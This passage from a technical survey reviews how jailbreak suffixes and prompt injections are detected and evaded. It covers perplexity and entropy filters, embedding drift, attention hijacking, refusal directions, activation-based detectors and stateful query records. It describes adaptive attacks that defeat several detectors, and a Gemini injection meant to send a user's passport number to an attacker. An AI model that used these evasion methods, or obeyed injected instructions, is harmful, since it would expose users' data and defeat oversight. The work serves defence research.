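The high perplexity that Jain and colleagues found in 2023 may reflect weak optimizers rather than the attacks themselves, since much of it came from searches that did not penalize unlikely text. GCG, which had failed in 2023, kept most of its success when Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to their filter. They argue that the earlier failures had created a false sense of security.

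The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their thresholds differed so much. The 2023 filters flagged 6% to 9% of harmless instructions, while the word-pair filter flagged about 0.1%. For a closer comparison, Boreiko and colleagues also ran random search on Llama 2 against whole-prompt and windowed filters like those of 2023, with thresholds set to pass 99.9% of harmless instructions. The attack succeeded 62% of the time against each filter, compared with 90% without a filter. The median attack needed about 1.5 times as much computation as usual to pass the word-pair filter, and nearly seven times as much to pass the windowed filter that used a language model.

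Counting the possible strings also gives a reason to doubt that an effective prompt has to be unlikely. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens. If natural text has a perplexity of 20, roughly $20^{20}$ of them, or about $10^{26}$, are natural. This fraction is so small that a search that ignores fluency will almost never end on a natural string. But an attacker still has about $10^{26}$ natural strings to choose from and needs only one that works. The count doesn't prove that any of them work, but later attacks provide examples.

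*LatentBreak* (2025) found that perplexity filters catch suffixes, wordy prompts and long templates, and introduced an optimized attack whose short, low-perplexity prompts pass those filters. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested a filter that scored the whole prompt in front of 13 models. It stopped GCG but missed suffixes that took little compute to find and were about as likely as ordinary instructions. A filter on the model's reply blocked suffixes at about the same rate regardless of how they were produced. A defender might do somewhat better by scoring only the suffix, if they could tell where it began.

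Perplexity filters can also miss attacks that disguise a request in fluent prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of such attacks. It flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the attack succeeded.

Some searches therefore commonly produce high-perplexity text, but attacks can succeed without it. It is less certain how much success an attacker must give up to stay under a strict perplexity threshold, and older estimates may soon be outdated. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new suffix-optimizing algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

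### Running totals of uncertainty

An attack that keeps the perplexity of the whole prompt normal may still change the text partway through. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point where an ordinary request gives way to an optimized suffix. They use the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token:

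$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Perplexity depends on the probability of the token that came next, while entropy depends only on the model's predictions before that token appeared.

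Optimized suffixes often raise the entropy, even when they are fluent. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that an attacker has more natural-sounding tokens to choose from where the model is uncertain. If the next word is almost certain, the attacker has to use it or choose something odd. Avoiding unlikely tokens might therefore remove one trace but create another, high entropy, by steering the search towards places where many tokens are likely.

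The detector first measures what is normal for the model. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt, which stays the same for every user, and takes the median $\hat\mu$. It also computes a typical spread $\hat\sigma$, equal to 1.48 times the median distance from $\hat\mu$. For each token of the user's message, it then updates a running sum that can't fall below zero:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

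If the sum reaches a threshold, the detector flags the prompt. Suppose the system prompt has a median entropy of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5, and the threshold is 4. A user's message consists of a four-token request and a four-token suffix:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of message | request | request | request | request | suffix | suffix | suffix | suffix |
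| Entropy $H_t$ | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Shift $Z_t$ | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Running sum $W_t$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

During the request, the ups and downs cancel and the sum keeps returning to zero. No token in the suffix is very unusual by itself, but all four are above normal, and the sum passes the threshold at token 7. The detector estimates that the suffix began at the token after the sum's last zero. Here it picks token 4, one token before the suffix actually begins.

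To test the method, Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 attacks from five families: GCG, BEAST, AdvPrompter (which trains a small language model to write suffixes), and two different attacks named AutoDAN. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual question set, which they chose to match the perplexity of three attack families that aim for fluency.

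Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 on the six models tested. This range reflects the test's design, so it doesn't estimate how well perplexity works on real traffic, where harmless prompts may be much more predictable. The running sum of entropy scored 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B and 0.82 to 0.91 across all six models. The best windowed perplexity filter for each model scored 0.77 to 0.91, tying with the running sum on one model and beating it on Vicuna-7B.

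Entropy turned out not to be the main reason for the improvement. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also applied the running sum to token loss, the negative log-probability that perplexity averages. On LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROCs were:

| Signal | Highest single token | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Token loss | 0.783 | 0.918 |
| Entropy | 0.706 | 0.878 |

The running sum helped with both signals, and token loss did better than entropy. Perplexity was therefore still useful for detecting these attacks when the detector looked for a sustained change instead of averaging over the whole prompt. However, about a fifth of the attacks came from GCG, which does not optimize for fluency. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy as their main signal because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

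A smaller test on the same model used harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. A windowed filter's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67, and at its best threshold the filter flagged 99% of harmless prompts. The running sum's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90, which supports the idea that the running sum responds more to a change within the prompt than to difficult text in general.

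The running sum still raised too many false alarms to work alone. In the same smaller test, with the perplexities matched, the threshold that caught 84% of attacks also flagged 29% of harmless prompts. A more realistic use is deciding which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, about 4% of them attacks, the running sum let one classifier skip 42% of prompts without lowering its overall score.

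The detector was good at locating the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, all its alarms on attacked prompts came inside the suffix, whereas alarms from windowed filters often began before it. A defender who knows roughly where the suffix starts can run the prompt with and without it and compare the replies. The comparison could provide evidence of the objective as well as of tampering, though Alshaalan and Rodrigues didn't try it.

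The results are weaker evidence about new attacks. When the threshold was chosen without the family of attacks used for testing, the running sum no longer outperformed windowed perplexity at the standard setting. Its average F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of attacks caught, were 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the windowed filters. At a more sensitive setting, the running sum again did slightly better. The models are also old, with LLaMA-2 and Vicuna dating from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024.

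None of the attacks was optimized to keep the running sum low and so evade this detector, although several families were optimized for low perplexity and some of the GCG suffixes targeted LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker might try this. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the sum, just as they can compute perplexity, so the tests on perplexity filters suggest that an adaptive attack would work but be harder to carry out. It could be much harder if fluent and effective suffixes need places where the model is uncertain.

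### Readable and unreadable injections

Google DeepMind tested perplexity filters on newer models and a different threat, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email it has to summarize. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) optimized injections to make Gemini send a user's private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker.

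The attacks used three kinds of search. Beam search starts with a plain instruction and adds apparently random tokens to the end. In the other two, actor–critic and TAP, a language model writes the injection as readable prose and revises it based on the target model's responses. All three have the same objective, so comparing them shows how much the traces in the text depend on the search method.

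For Gemini 1.5, the table gives the share of injections that the filter caught at a 1% false positive rate. For Gemini 2.0, it gives the success rate of the best injection from each search with the filter in place.

| Search | Gemini 1.5 Flash, caught | Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught | Gemini 2.0, success of unaware attack | Gemini 2.0, success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 75% | 68.75% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
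| Actor–critic | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

On Gemini 1.5, the filter caught most of the unreadable injections and none of the readable ones. The readable injections were also optimized, but the search chose among prompts that a language model wrote, so it didn't have to depart from ordinary prose.

The Gemini 2.0 results seem to contradict the high detection rate for beam search, but they measure something else. If a filter catches three quarters of an attacker's injections, the attacker can use one of the others. Shi and colleagues report the success of the best injection from each search, tested on many conversations that the search had not seen. (The task was different too, with the injection in a calendar event instead of an email.)

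Adapting to the filter made the actor–critic search more successful and the other two searches less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gave those two searches a poorer signal. Since an adaptive attacker can also use attacks designed without knowledge of the filter, 99.8% is a better guide to the risk than 62.4%.

Paraphrasing weakened some readable injections more than others. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing the email cut the success rate of the actor–critic attack from 97.6% to 1%, but cut TAP's only from 82.4% to 40%. On Gemini 2.0, a TAP attack that accounted for paraphrasing succeeded 95.2% of the time. Some readable injections apparently depend on their exact wording and others on what they ask for.

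In the examples that Shi and colleagues published, the attacker's objective appears in plain language even in the unreadable injections. The beam search example begins with an instruction to send an email containing a passport number, followed by random tokens. A perplexity filter responds to the random tokens, which don't indicate the objective. The objective is also explicit in the readable injections that the filter missed.

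## Embedding drift and traces in a language model's activations

Perplexity depends on how likely a text's words are, so an attack written in ordinary prose can have low perplexity. But the attack still has to change what the model does, so it might show up in the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. The embedding, the vector a model uses to represent an input, is the easiest of these to obtain. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that point in similar directions, so adding a hidden instruction to an email should change the direction of its embedding.

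### Measuring drift

Embedding drift measures how far the embedding turns. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of a clean text and $f(x')$ is the embedding of an altered version, then

$$\text{Drift}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x')}{\|f(x)\| \, \|f(x')\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and the clean text was at (1, 0). An altered text at (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a drift of 0.2. A text at (0, 1) would have a drift of 1. A text at (2, 0) would have no drift, because drift depends only on the vectors' directions.

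A text at (0.8, −0.6) would also have a drift of 0.2, although it lies on the other side of the clean text and presumably means something different. The score measures the size of the change but not its direction. Drift could be a trace of tampering, but a defender would have to examine the embeddings themselves to learn anything about the objective.

### A drift detector for emails

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, use drift to detect prompt injections in emails that an AI assistant processes. Their method has four steps:

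1. They collected injected emails from a public contest, whose entries Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) published as *LLMail-Inject*. GPT-3.5 wrote a clean version of each email. This gave them about 86,000 pairs of an injected email and its clean version, and they generated as many pairs of two clean texts.
2. They tuned an encoder, the model that turns a text into an embedding, on about 7% of the pairs. The training taught it to treat two clean texts as similar, and an injected email and its clean version as dissimilar.
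3. They computed the drift for each pair in a separate test set.
4. They fitted two bell curves to the drift scores, one for clean pairs and one for injected pairs, and put the threshold near where the curves cross. They adjusted it to flag about half of all pairs, with a limit of 3% on false positives.

The test set had 51,603 pairs, half of them injected. Accuracy was about 95% with three of the four encoders:

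| Encoder | Accuracy | Injected pairs caught | Clean pairs flagged, as reported | Clean pairs flagged, as implied by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.8% | 81.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.3% | 94.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 95.5% | 94.5% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The last two columns should agree, but they don't. Both average about 3%, and in both the Llama encoder exceeds the intended limit.

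The larger problem is that the detector compares each email with a clean counterpart, which a real inbox doesn't contain. A defender could have a language model write one for every email, as Sekar and colleagues did to build their dataset. But that model would have to recognize the injection to remove it, and recognizing injections is most of the detector's task.

It is also unclear what the drift measures. Sekar and colleagues publish five example pairs, and in all five the attacker wants the assistant to send an email containing the word "confirmation". In four of them, GPT-3.5 produced the "clean" version by removing fake system markers, exclamation marks or scrambled text, but kept the attacker's instruction. If these examples are typical, much of the drift comes from how attackers present the instruction, and an email can be labeled clean and still contain the attacker's objective. The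 detection rates fit this explanation. The three larger encoders caught 98% of attacks that used odd characters and formatting, but 90% to 91% of those that simply redirected the assistant to another task.

"Zero-shot" usually means that a method needs no examples of the task, but this encoder was trained on injected emails from the same contest. It may also have learned to recognize GPT-3.5's writing style, since GPT-3.5 wrote the clean versions and contestants wrote the attacks. The threshold is meant to flag half of all inputs, which makes sense only when about half of them are attacks.

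These results are only indirect evidence about optimized attacks. The contestants had no access to the model's weights, which gradient methods require, and most of the emails didn't come from a gradient search. None of the contestants were trying to avoid this detector. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate a prompt so that its embedding gets past the detector.

### How many alarms are real

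Even if the detector worked this well on real email, most of its alarms would be false. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $R$ the share of attacks that the detector catches (its recall) and $F$ its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

If a detector has a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 3%, 97% of its alarms are real when half the inputs are attacks. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 emails contain 100 attacks. The detector catches about 95 of them but also flags 2,997 harmless emails, so only about 3% of its alarms are real. With the Llama encoder's reported false positive rate of 5.5%, the share falls to 1.7%.

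For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.095%. Like the running sum of entropy, a detector with a 3% rate could still serve as a first filter for a slower check. It couldn't be left to delete emails by itself, because it would delete about 32 harmless ones for each attack it stopped.

### Attention at the end of the prompt

An embedding summarizes a whole text, but the model's inner layers can show more directly how an adversarial suffix works. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token, and a step called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. Because these tokens come last, the information that reaches them strongly influences how the reply starts.

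Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last of these tokens. If $Y$ is the total output of attention there in one layer and $Y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, then the group's dominance is

$$\hat D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y \rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

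Suppose the total is (4, 2), made up of (3, 1) from the suffix, (0.5, 1) from the request and (0.5, 0) from everything else. The suffix's dominance is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.7. The request has 0.2 and the rest has 0.1, so the shares add up to 1.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix they tried, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output came from the suffix and almost none from the harmful request.

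Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized each suffix for a single request and then tested it on 741. Most worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55 in the most informative layer, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The pattern was similar among prompts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a result of the model answering.

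They also intervened in the model to test whether the suffix's influence on the final tokens causes the jailbreak. When they blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, the attacks consistently failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally made them fail. In the opposite test, they copied the attention outputs at the final tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

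A milder intervention might serve as a defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's message to the final tokens by attention score, and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They did this for every prompt, so they didn't need to detect attacks first.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Change in score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
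| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

These were existing suffixes, so the results don't show how well suppression would work against suffixes optimized with suppression in place. Ben-Tov and colleagues also didn't turn dominance into a detector with a threshold and a false positive rate. A high score from such a detector would show that one part of the prompt was overriding the rest, but it wouldn't reveal the subject of the attack, because the most dominant suffixes work with many different requests.

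### The refusal and compliance directions

The final tokens are also where researchers have looked for the model's tendency to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

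$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal in a separate test. When they removed the part of every activation that lay along this direction, the models answered harmful requests that they had nearly always refused before. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

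Arditi and colleagues then examined how a suffix affects the refusal direction in a small Qwen model, using 128 harmful requests. With a random suffix, the activations still pointed strongly in the refusal direction. With an adversarial suffix of the same length, they pointed that way only about as much as for harmless requests. The parts of the model that contribute most to refusal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, much as Ben-Tov and colleagues later found. Arditi and colleagues tested only one adversarial suffix on one model, and they caution that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

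Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, provide evidence on a much larger scale. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and measured how far each suffix pushes the activation $a$ back along the refusal direction $v$:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v \rangle$$

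Among the suffix properties Ball and colleagues measured, this push best predicted whether a suffix would work on a request it was not optimized for. When they analysed the push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by 35 on Llama 2. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and when they analysed the factors together, those shifts raised the odds of success on two models and lowered them on the other two.

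The similarity between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success. A suffix therefore seems to depend little on the subject of the request it was optimized for, so a defender is less likely to be able to recover that subject from the suffix's effect on the model.

Gradient attacks may also move activations in a common direction. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) define an attack's direction as the average difference between activations with and without the jailbreak. As GCG ran on Llama 2, this direction changed less and less, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between steps 100 and 200 and 0.98 between steps 400 and 500. The activations also moved further from refusal. LeVi and colleagues conclude that each gradient attack converges on a single "compliance direction".

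The compliance direction is defined separately for each attack and set of prompts, so the finding doesn't mean that all attacks share one. Some of the similarity is unsurprising because GCG changes one token at a time, so each suffix resembles the one before it. If different attacks have different compliance directions, the activations might contain a trace of the attack method. A detector called JBShield already uses a separate "jailbreak" direction for each family of attacks.

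The refusal and compliance directions are the closest the activations come to a trace of the objective, since the attacker wants the model to answer instead of refusing. But they indicate only that general aim, which is much the same for every jailbreak. An attack with a different purpose, such as making a model give a particular number, might not affect refusal.

### Following a prompt through the layers

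Harmless prompts produce a weak refusal signal, so a weak signal isn't enough to detect an attack. A detector also needs some sign that the model is treating a harmful request as harmless. Such signs seem to exist. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts across eight models using the models' internal representations.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for a change partway through the model. They assume that the activations of ordinary prompts lie near a manifold, a curved surface within a larger space. Their detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful examples, none of them jailbreaks. In each layer, it sorts the examples by distance from the prompt, nearest first, and records the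 position of the first harmless one.

If the three closest examples are harmful and the fourth is harmless, the rank is 4. A harmless prompt might have ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 1 in four successive layers, while a jailbreak might have ranks of 7, 9, 6 and 1 because it starts close to the harmful examples and ends among the harmless ones. This example uses only the nearest harmless example, but MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest. A standard anomaly detector, trained only on harmless prompts, then flags unusual sequences.

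Across ten kinds of jailbreak and four models, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.94 and did better than seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. It also wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. Four other detectors that read internal signals flagged 3% to 32% of these questions, and one that uses a separate language model as a judge flagged 55%. MTK had an advantage on this test because its harmless examples included 200 questions from the same collection as the test questions. But adding such questions to the other detectors' training data often made them miss more attacks.

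Detection is still a problem when attacks are rare. The table shows MTK's results for GCG at three false positive rates, and the share of alarms that would be real if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack.

| False positive rate | GCG attacks caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 74% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 16% |

With the strictest threshold, MTK misses four out of five attacks and most of its alarms are still false.

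### Causes and by-products

Whether an attacker can avoid these detectors depends on whether the signals the detectors use help cause the attack's success or are by-products of it. If an attack works only by weakening refusal, the attacker can't restore refusal without making the attack fail. But if unusual activations in some layer just tend to accompany the suffixes that GCG finds, a different search method might find suffixes that work without producing those activations.

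The blocking experiments are good evidence that the suffix's influence on the final tokens helps cause the attack to succeed, at least for the GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested. The experiments don't show that a successful attack needs unusually high dominance. Many suffixes with lower dominance also worked, though on fewer requests, and a readable jailbreak may not have a separate suffix.

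Weak refusal is more likely to be something every jailbreak needs, because adding or removing the refusal direction changes the model's answer. But like the unavoidable part of the perturbation in the 100-pixel classifier, it mostly reflects the model's own decision, and harmless prompts also produce it. Anything that distinguishes an attack from a harmless prompt must be elsewhere in the activations' thousands of dimensions, where the attacker may have more freedom.

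Some of the signals that classifiers pick up are probably by-products of the attack. The models in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* included base models, which have had no chat training, and "abliterated" models, whose tendency to refuse had been removed. If jailbreaks stand out even in models with little or no refusal to suppress, the classifier may be responding partly to the unusual form of the prompts.

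Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences for language models, including the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested and at least five detectors that read a model's internal signals. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of adaptive attacks on four of these detectors and on MTK, with thresholds set for about 5% false positives. Of the four detectors, HiddenDetect measures similarity to a refusal direction, SaP checks whether activations stay inside a learned safe region, GradSafe compares gradients, and HSF is a small classifier that uses the last layer.

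| Detector | Unaware GCG caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive GCG caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive GCG caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The attacker could hide the first four signals from the detector and still carry out the attack, which suggests that the signals were by-products. On Vicuna, the adaptive attacks still got past the model's refusals 81% to 92% of the time.

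MTK held up much better, but this doesn't show that its signal is unavoidable. Its ranks change in jumps, so the search had no gradient to follow and had to optimize a substitute for the detector's score. A better substitute might work. In one setting MTK caught only 29% of attacks, although just 21% of all attacks in that setting got past the model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at most 19% of attempts in any setting both succeeded and escaped detection. They multiplied the success rate by the share of attacks missed, which assumes that the two are independent. They acknowledge that a future attack might keep its activations among those of harmless prompts in every layer.

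Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, argue more directly that one signal is hard to remove. They first built an adaptive attack that succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against JBShield, which had reportedly stopped every GCG-based attack on Llama 3 8B. They then built a new detector that measures similarity to the refusal direction in three layers at each of the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It flags a prompt if these numbers are unlike those of both harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones.

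Derya and Sunar's new detector caught all 164 of the prompts they had made to attack JBShield at a 5% false positive rate, and 81% of them at a 1% rate. When they attacked their own detector, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. They attribute this to a conflict between two things an attacker has to do at once, suppress refusal and look harmless.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Models don't normally refuse harmless prompts, so suppressing refusal should make a prompt look more harmless, as it did in the experiment by Arditi and colleagues. In Derya and Sunar's own tests, every prompt that escaped detection had also suppressed refusal. Their published loss for the adaptive attack also seems to reward moving away from the harmless prompts, although the stated aim is to move towards them. If their code matches the formula, the 7% may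 be due more to a faulty attack than to a robust detector.

The detector also missed many attacks that weren't designed to avoid it. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 88% of ordinary GCG attacks and 72% of AutoDAN attacks, but only 58% of the readable prompts from PAIR. Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR's prompts produce activations close to those of harmless ones. PAIR also finds its prompts through an automated search, so optimization doesn't always produce the unusual activations this detector relies on.

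The strongest evidence that attacks can avoid leaving traces in activations comes from attackers who can alter a model's input embeddings directly instead of choosing tokens. Derya and Sunar describe earlier work by Bailey and colleagues in which such attackers got harmful answers while the model's activations passed as harmless. Real users can only send tokens, which gives them far fewer inputs to choose from. It is not yet known whether they could do the same against the newest detectors.

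## Traces left by the search: query records and traps set for the optimizer

The detectors described so far examine a finished input. If an attacker optimized that input by querying a hosted model, the model's operator may also have a record of the attempts that led to it. An operator can also alter the model in advance so that searches against it tend to produce recognizable inputs.

### Why a search sends similar queries

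PGD and GCG need gradients, which an attacker can compute only with a copy of the model. Someone attacking a hosted model sees only its outputs and has to estimate the gradient by trial and error. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes how an attack called NES does this when an image classifier returns only a label. At each step, NES tries four random directions. For each one, it sends 50 slightly different images and counts how many get the target label. A single step therefore takes 200 nearly identical queries, and the estimate would be poor if the images were much further apart.

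The Boundary attack starts with a photograph of the target class and gradually changes it toward the image the attacker wants to disguise, while keeping the target label. It doesn't estimate gradients, and each query differs only a little from an earlier one.

### Detectors that remember past queries

Chen and colleagues built a detector that keeps a record of each user's recent queries. A neural network converts each image into a short code, and similar images get similar codes. The detector measures the average distance between a new query's code and the 50 nearest codes in the record, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that a random stream of training images would set off an alarm 0.1% of the time. After an alarm, the operator cancels the account and clears the record.

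On CIFAR-10, NES needed an average of 325,200 queries per adversarial image and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both triggered about one alarm per 51 queries, which is about as fast as a detector that needs 50 earlier queries can respond. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one image.

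Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who altered each query to make the sequence look less repetitive. With every simple alteration they tried, the NES attack either failed or still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is a faster detector that compares queries from all accounts. It rounds off an image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping strips and converts each strip into a code that is hard to reverse. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint, and rejects a query if more than 25 of its codes match an earlier fingerprint.

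The detector caught all five attacks tested on four image datasets. It flagged four of the attacks within 2 to 7 queries on average, and the Boundary attack within 19 to 48. When flagged queries were rejected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the 2019 detector, the same attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 if the attacker continued from new accounts. The 2019 detector clears its record after each alarm, so it can flag at most about 2% of the queries.

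### Whether the queries have to be similar

Li and colleagues call this similarity "a fundamental invariant" of query-based attacks. Their reasoning is that the finished image has to be close to the original, so the attacker must send at least some images that are close to one another. If two queries $x_i$ and $x_j$ are both within the size limit $\varepsilon$ of the original $x_0$, then

$$\|x_i - x_j\| \le \|x_i - x_0\| + \|x_0 - x_j\| \le 2\varepsilon$$

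This is weaker than it sounds, because only the finished image has to be within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the attacker doesn't have to send the original at all. Even two images within $2\varepsilon$ of each other may not have matching fingerprints. A looser matching rule would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless images. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors.

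Blacklight's designers tested it against adaptive attacks that added noise to the queries or rotated and shifted them, and it still detected every attack that succeeded. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for a daily reset of the database would have needed 1,092 days with the fastest attack.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng and Hooda (2023) describe a later, adaptive attack on this kind of defence. It first learns how the detector behaves, then chooses its queries accordingly. They applied this strategy to six existing attacks and raised success rates against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within what they considered a reasonable number of queries. So although these searches normally produce similar queries, an attacker can apparently avoid the kinds of similarity that those detectors measured.

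The false positive rates may also be higher in practice, because both detectors' designers measured them on collections of mostly unrelated photographs, and real users often send several pictures of the same thing. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that both detectors might flag a series of stills from a security camera.

A query record could be better evidence of the objective than the finished image. In a targeted Boundary attack, the queries begin with a picture of the target class and end with something close to the original image, while the label stays the same. An operator who kept the images and labels could see which image the attacker was disguising and as what class. But these detectors don't keep the images. Blacklight stores only its irreversible codes, and the earlier detector stores compressed codes, partly to protect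 users' privacy. The studies measured how well the detectors recognized attacks and didn't try to recover the objective.

### Searches that leave the operator no record

If the attacker runs the search on an open-weight model, the operator of the target model has no record of it. The attacker can send just the finished input and rely on it also working on the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, by definition, can't detect such attacks, and propose combining it with a defence against transfer.

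Attacks that use only a few queries are also harder to detect. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries left per attack, Blacklight still caught at least 89% of attacks of each type. With ten left, it caught between 31% and 100%, depending on the type. An attacker who ran most of the search offline and only finished it on the target might therefore leave very little evidence.

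The same limits apply to language models. A typical GCG run might take 500 steps and try 64 suffixes at each, producing 32,000 nearly identical prompts. These would be conspicuous in a service's logs, but the attacker has to run GCG on their own copy of a model, so the prompts don't reach those logs. The resulting suffix may not work on the service's model.

Searches such as PAIR and TAP query the target repeatedly, but they send reworded prose. A detector would have to recognize that the prompts have similar meanings and distinguish the search from an ordinary user rephrasing a question. The Blacklight paper leaves text to future work.

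### Trapdoors in image classifiers

A defender who can't observe the search may still be able to influence where it ends. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) train weaknesses called trapdoors into an image classifier. They expect an attacker's search to find these before the classifier's natural weaknesses.

For each class $y_t$ that they want to protect, they choose a faint pattern $\Delta$, such as five small squares of random noise blended into the image at 10% strength. They add the pattern to training images from other classes and train the classifier to label the results $y_t$:

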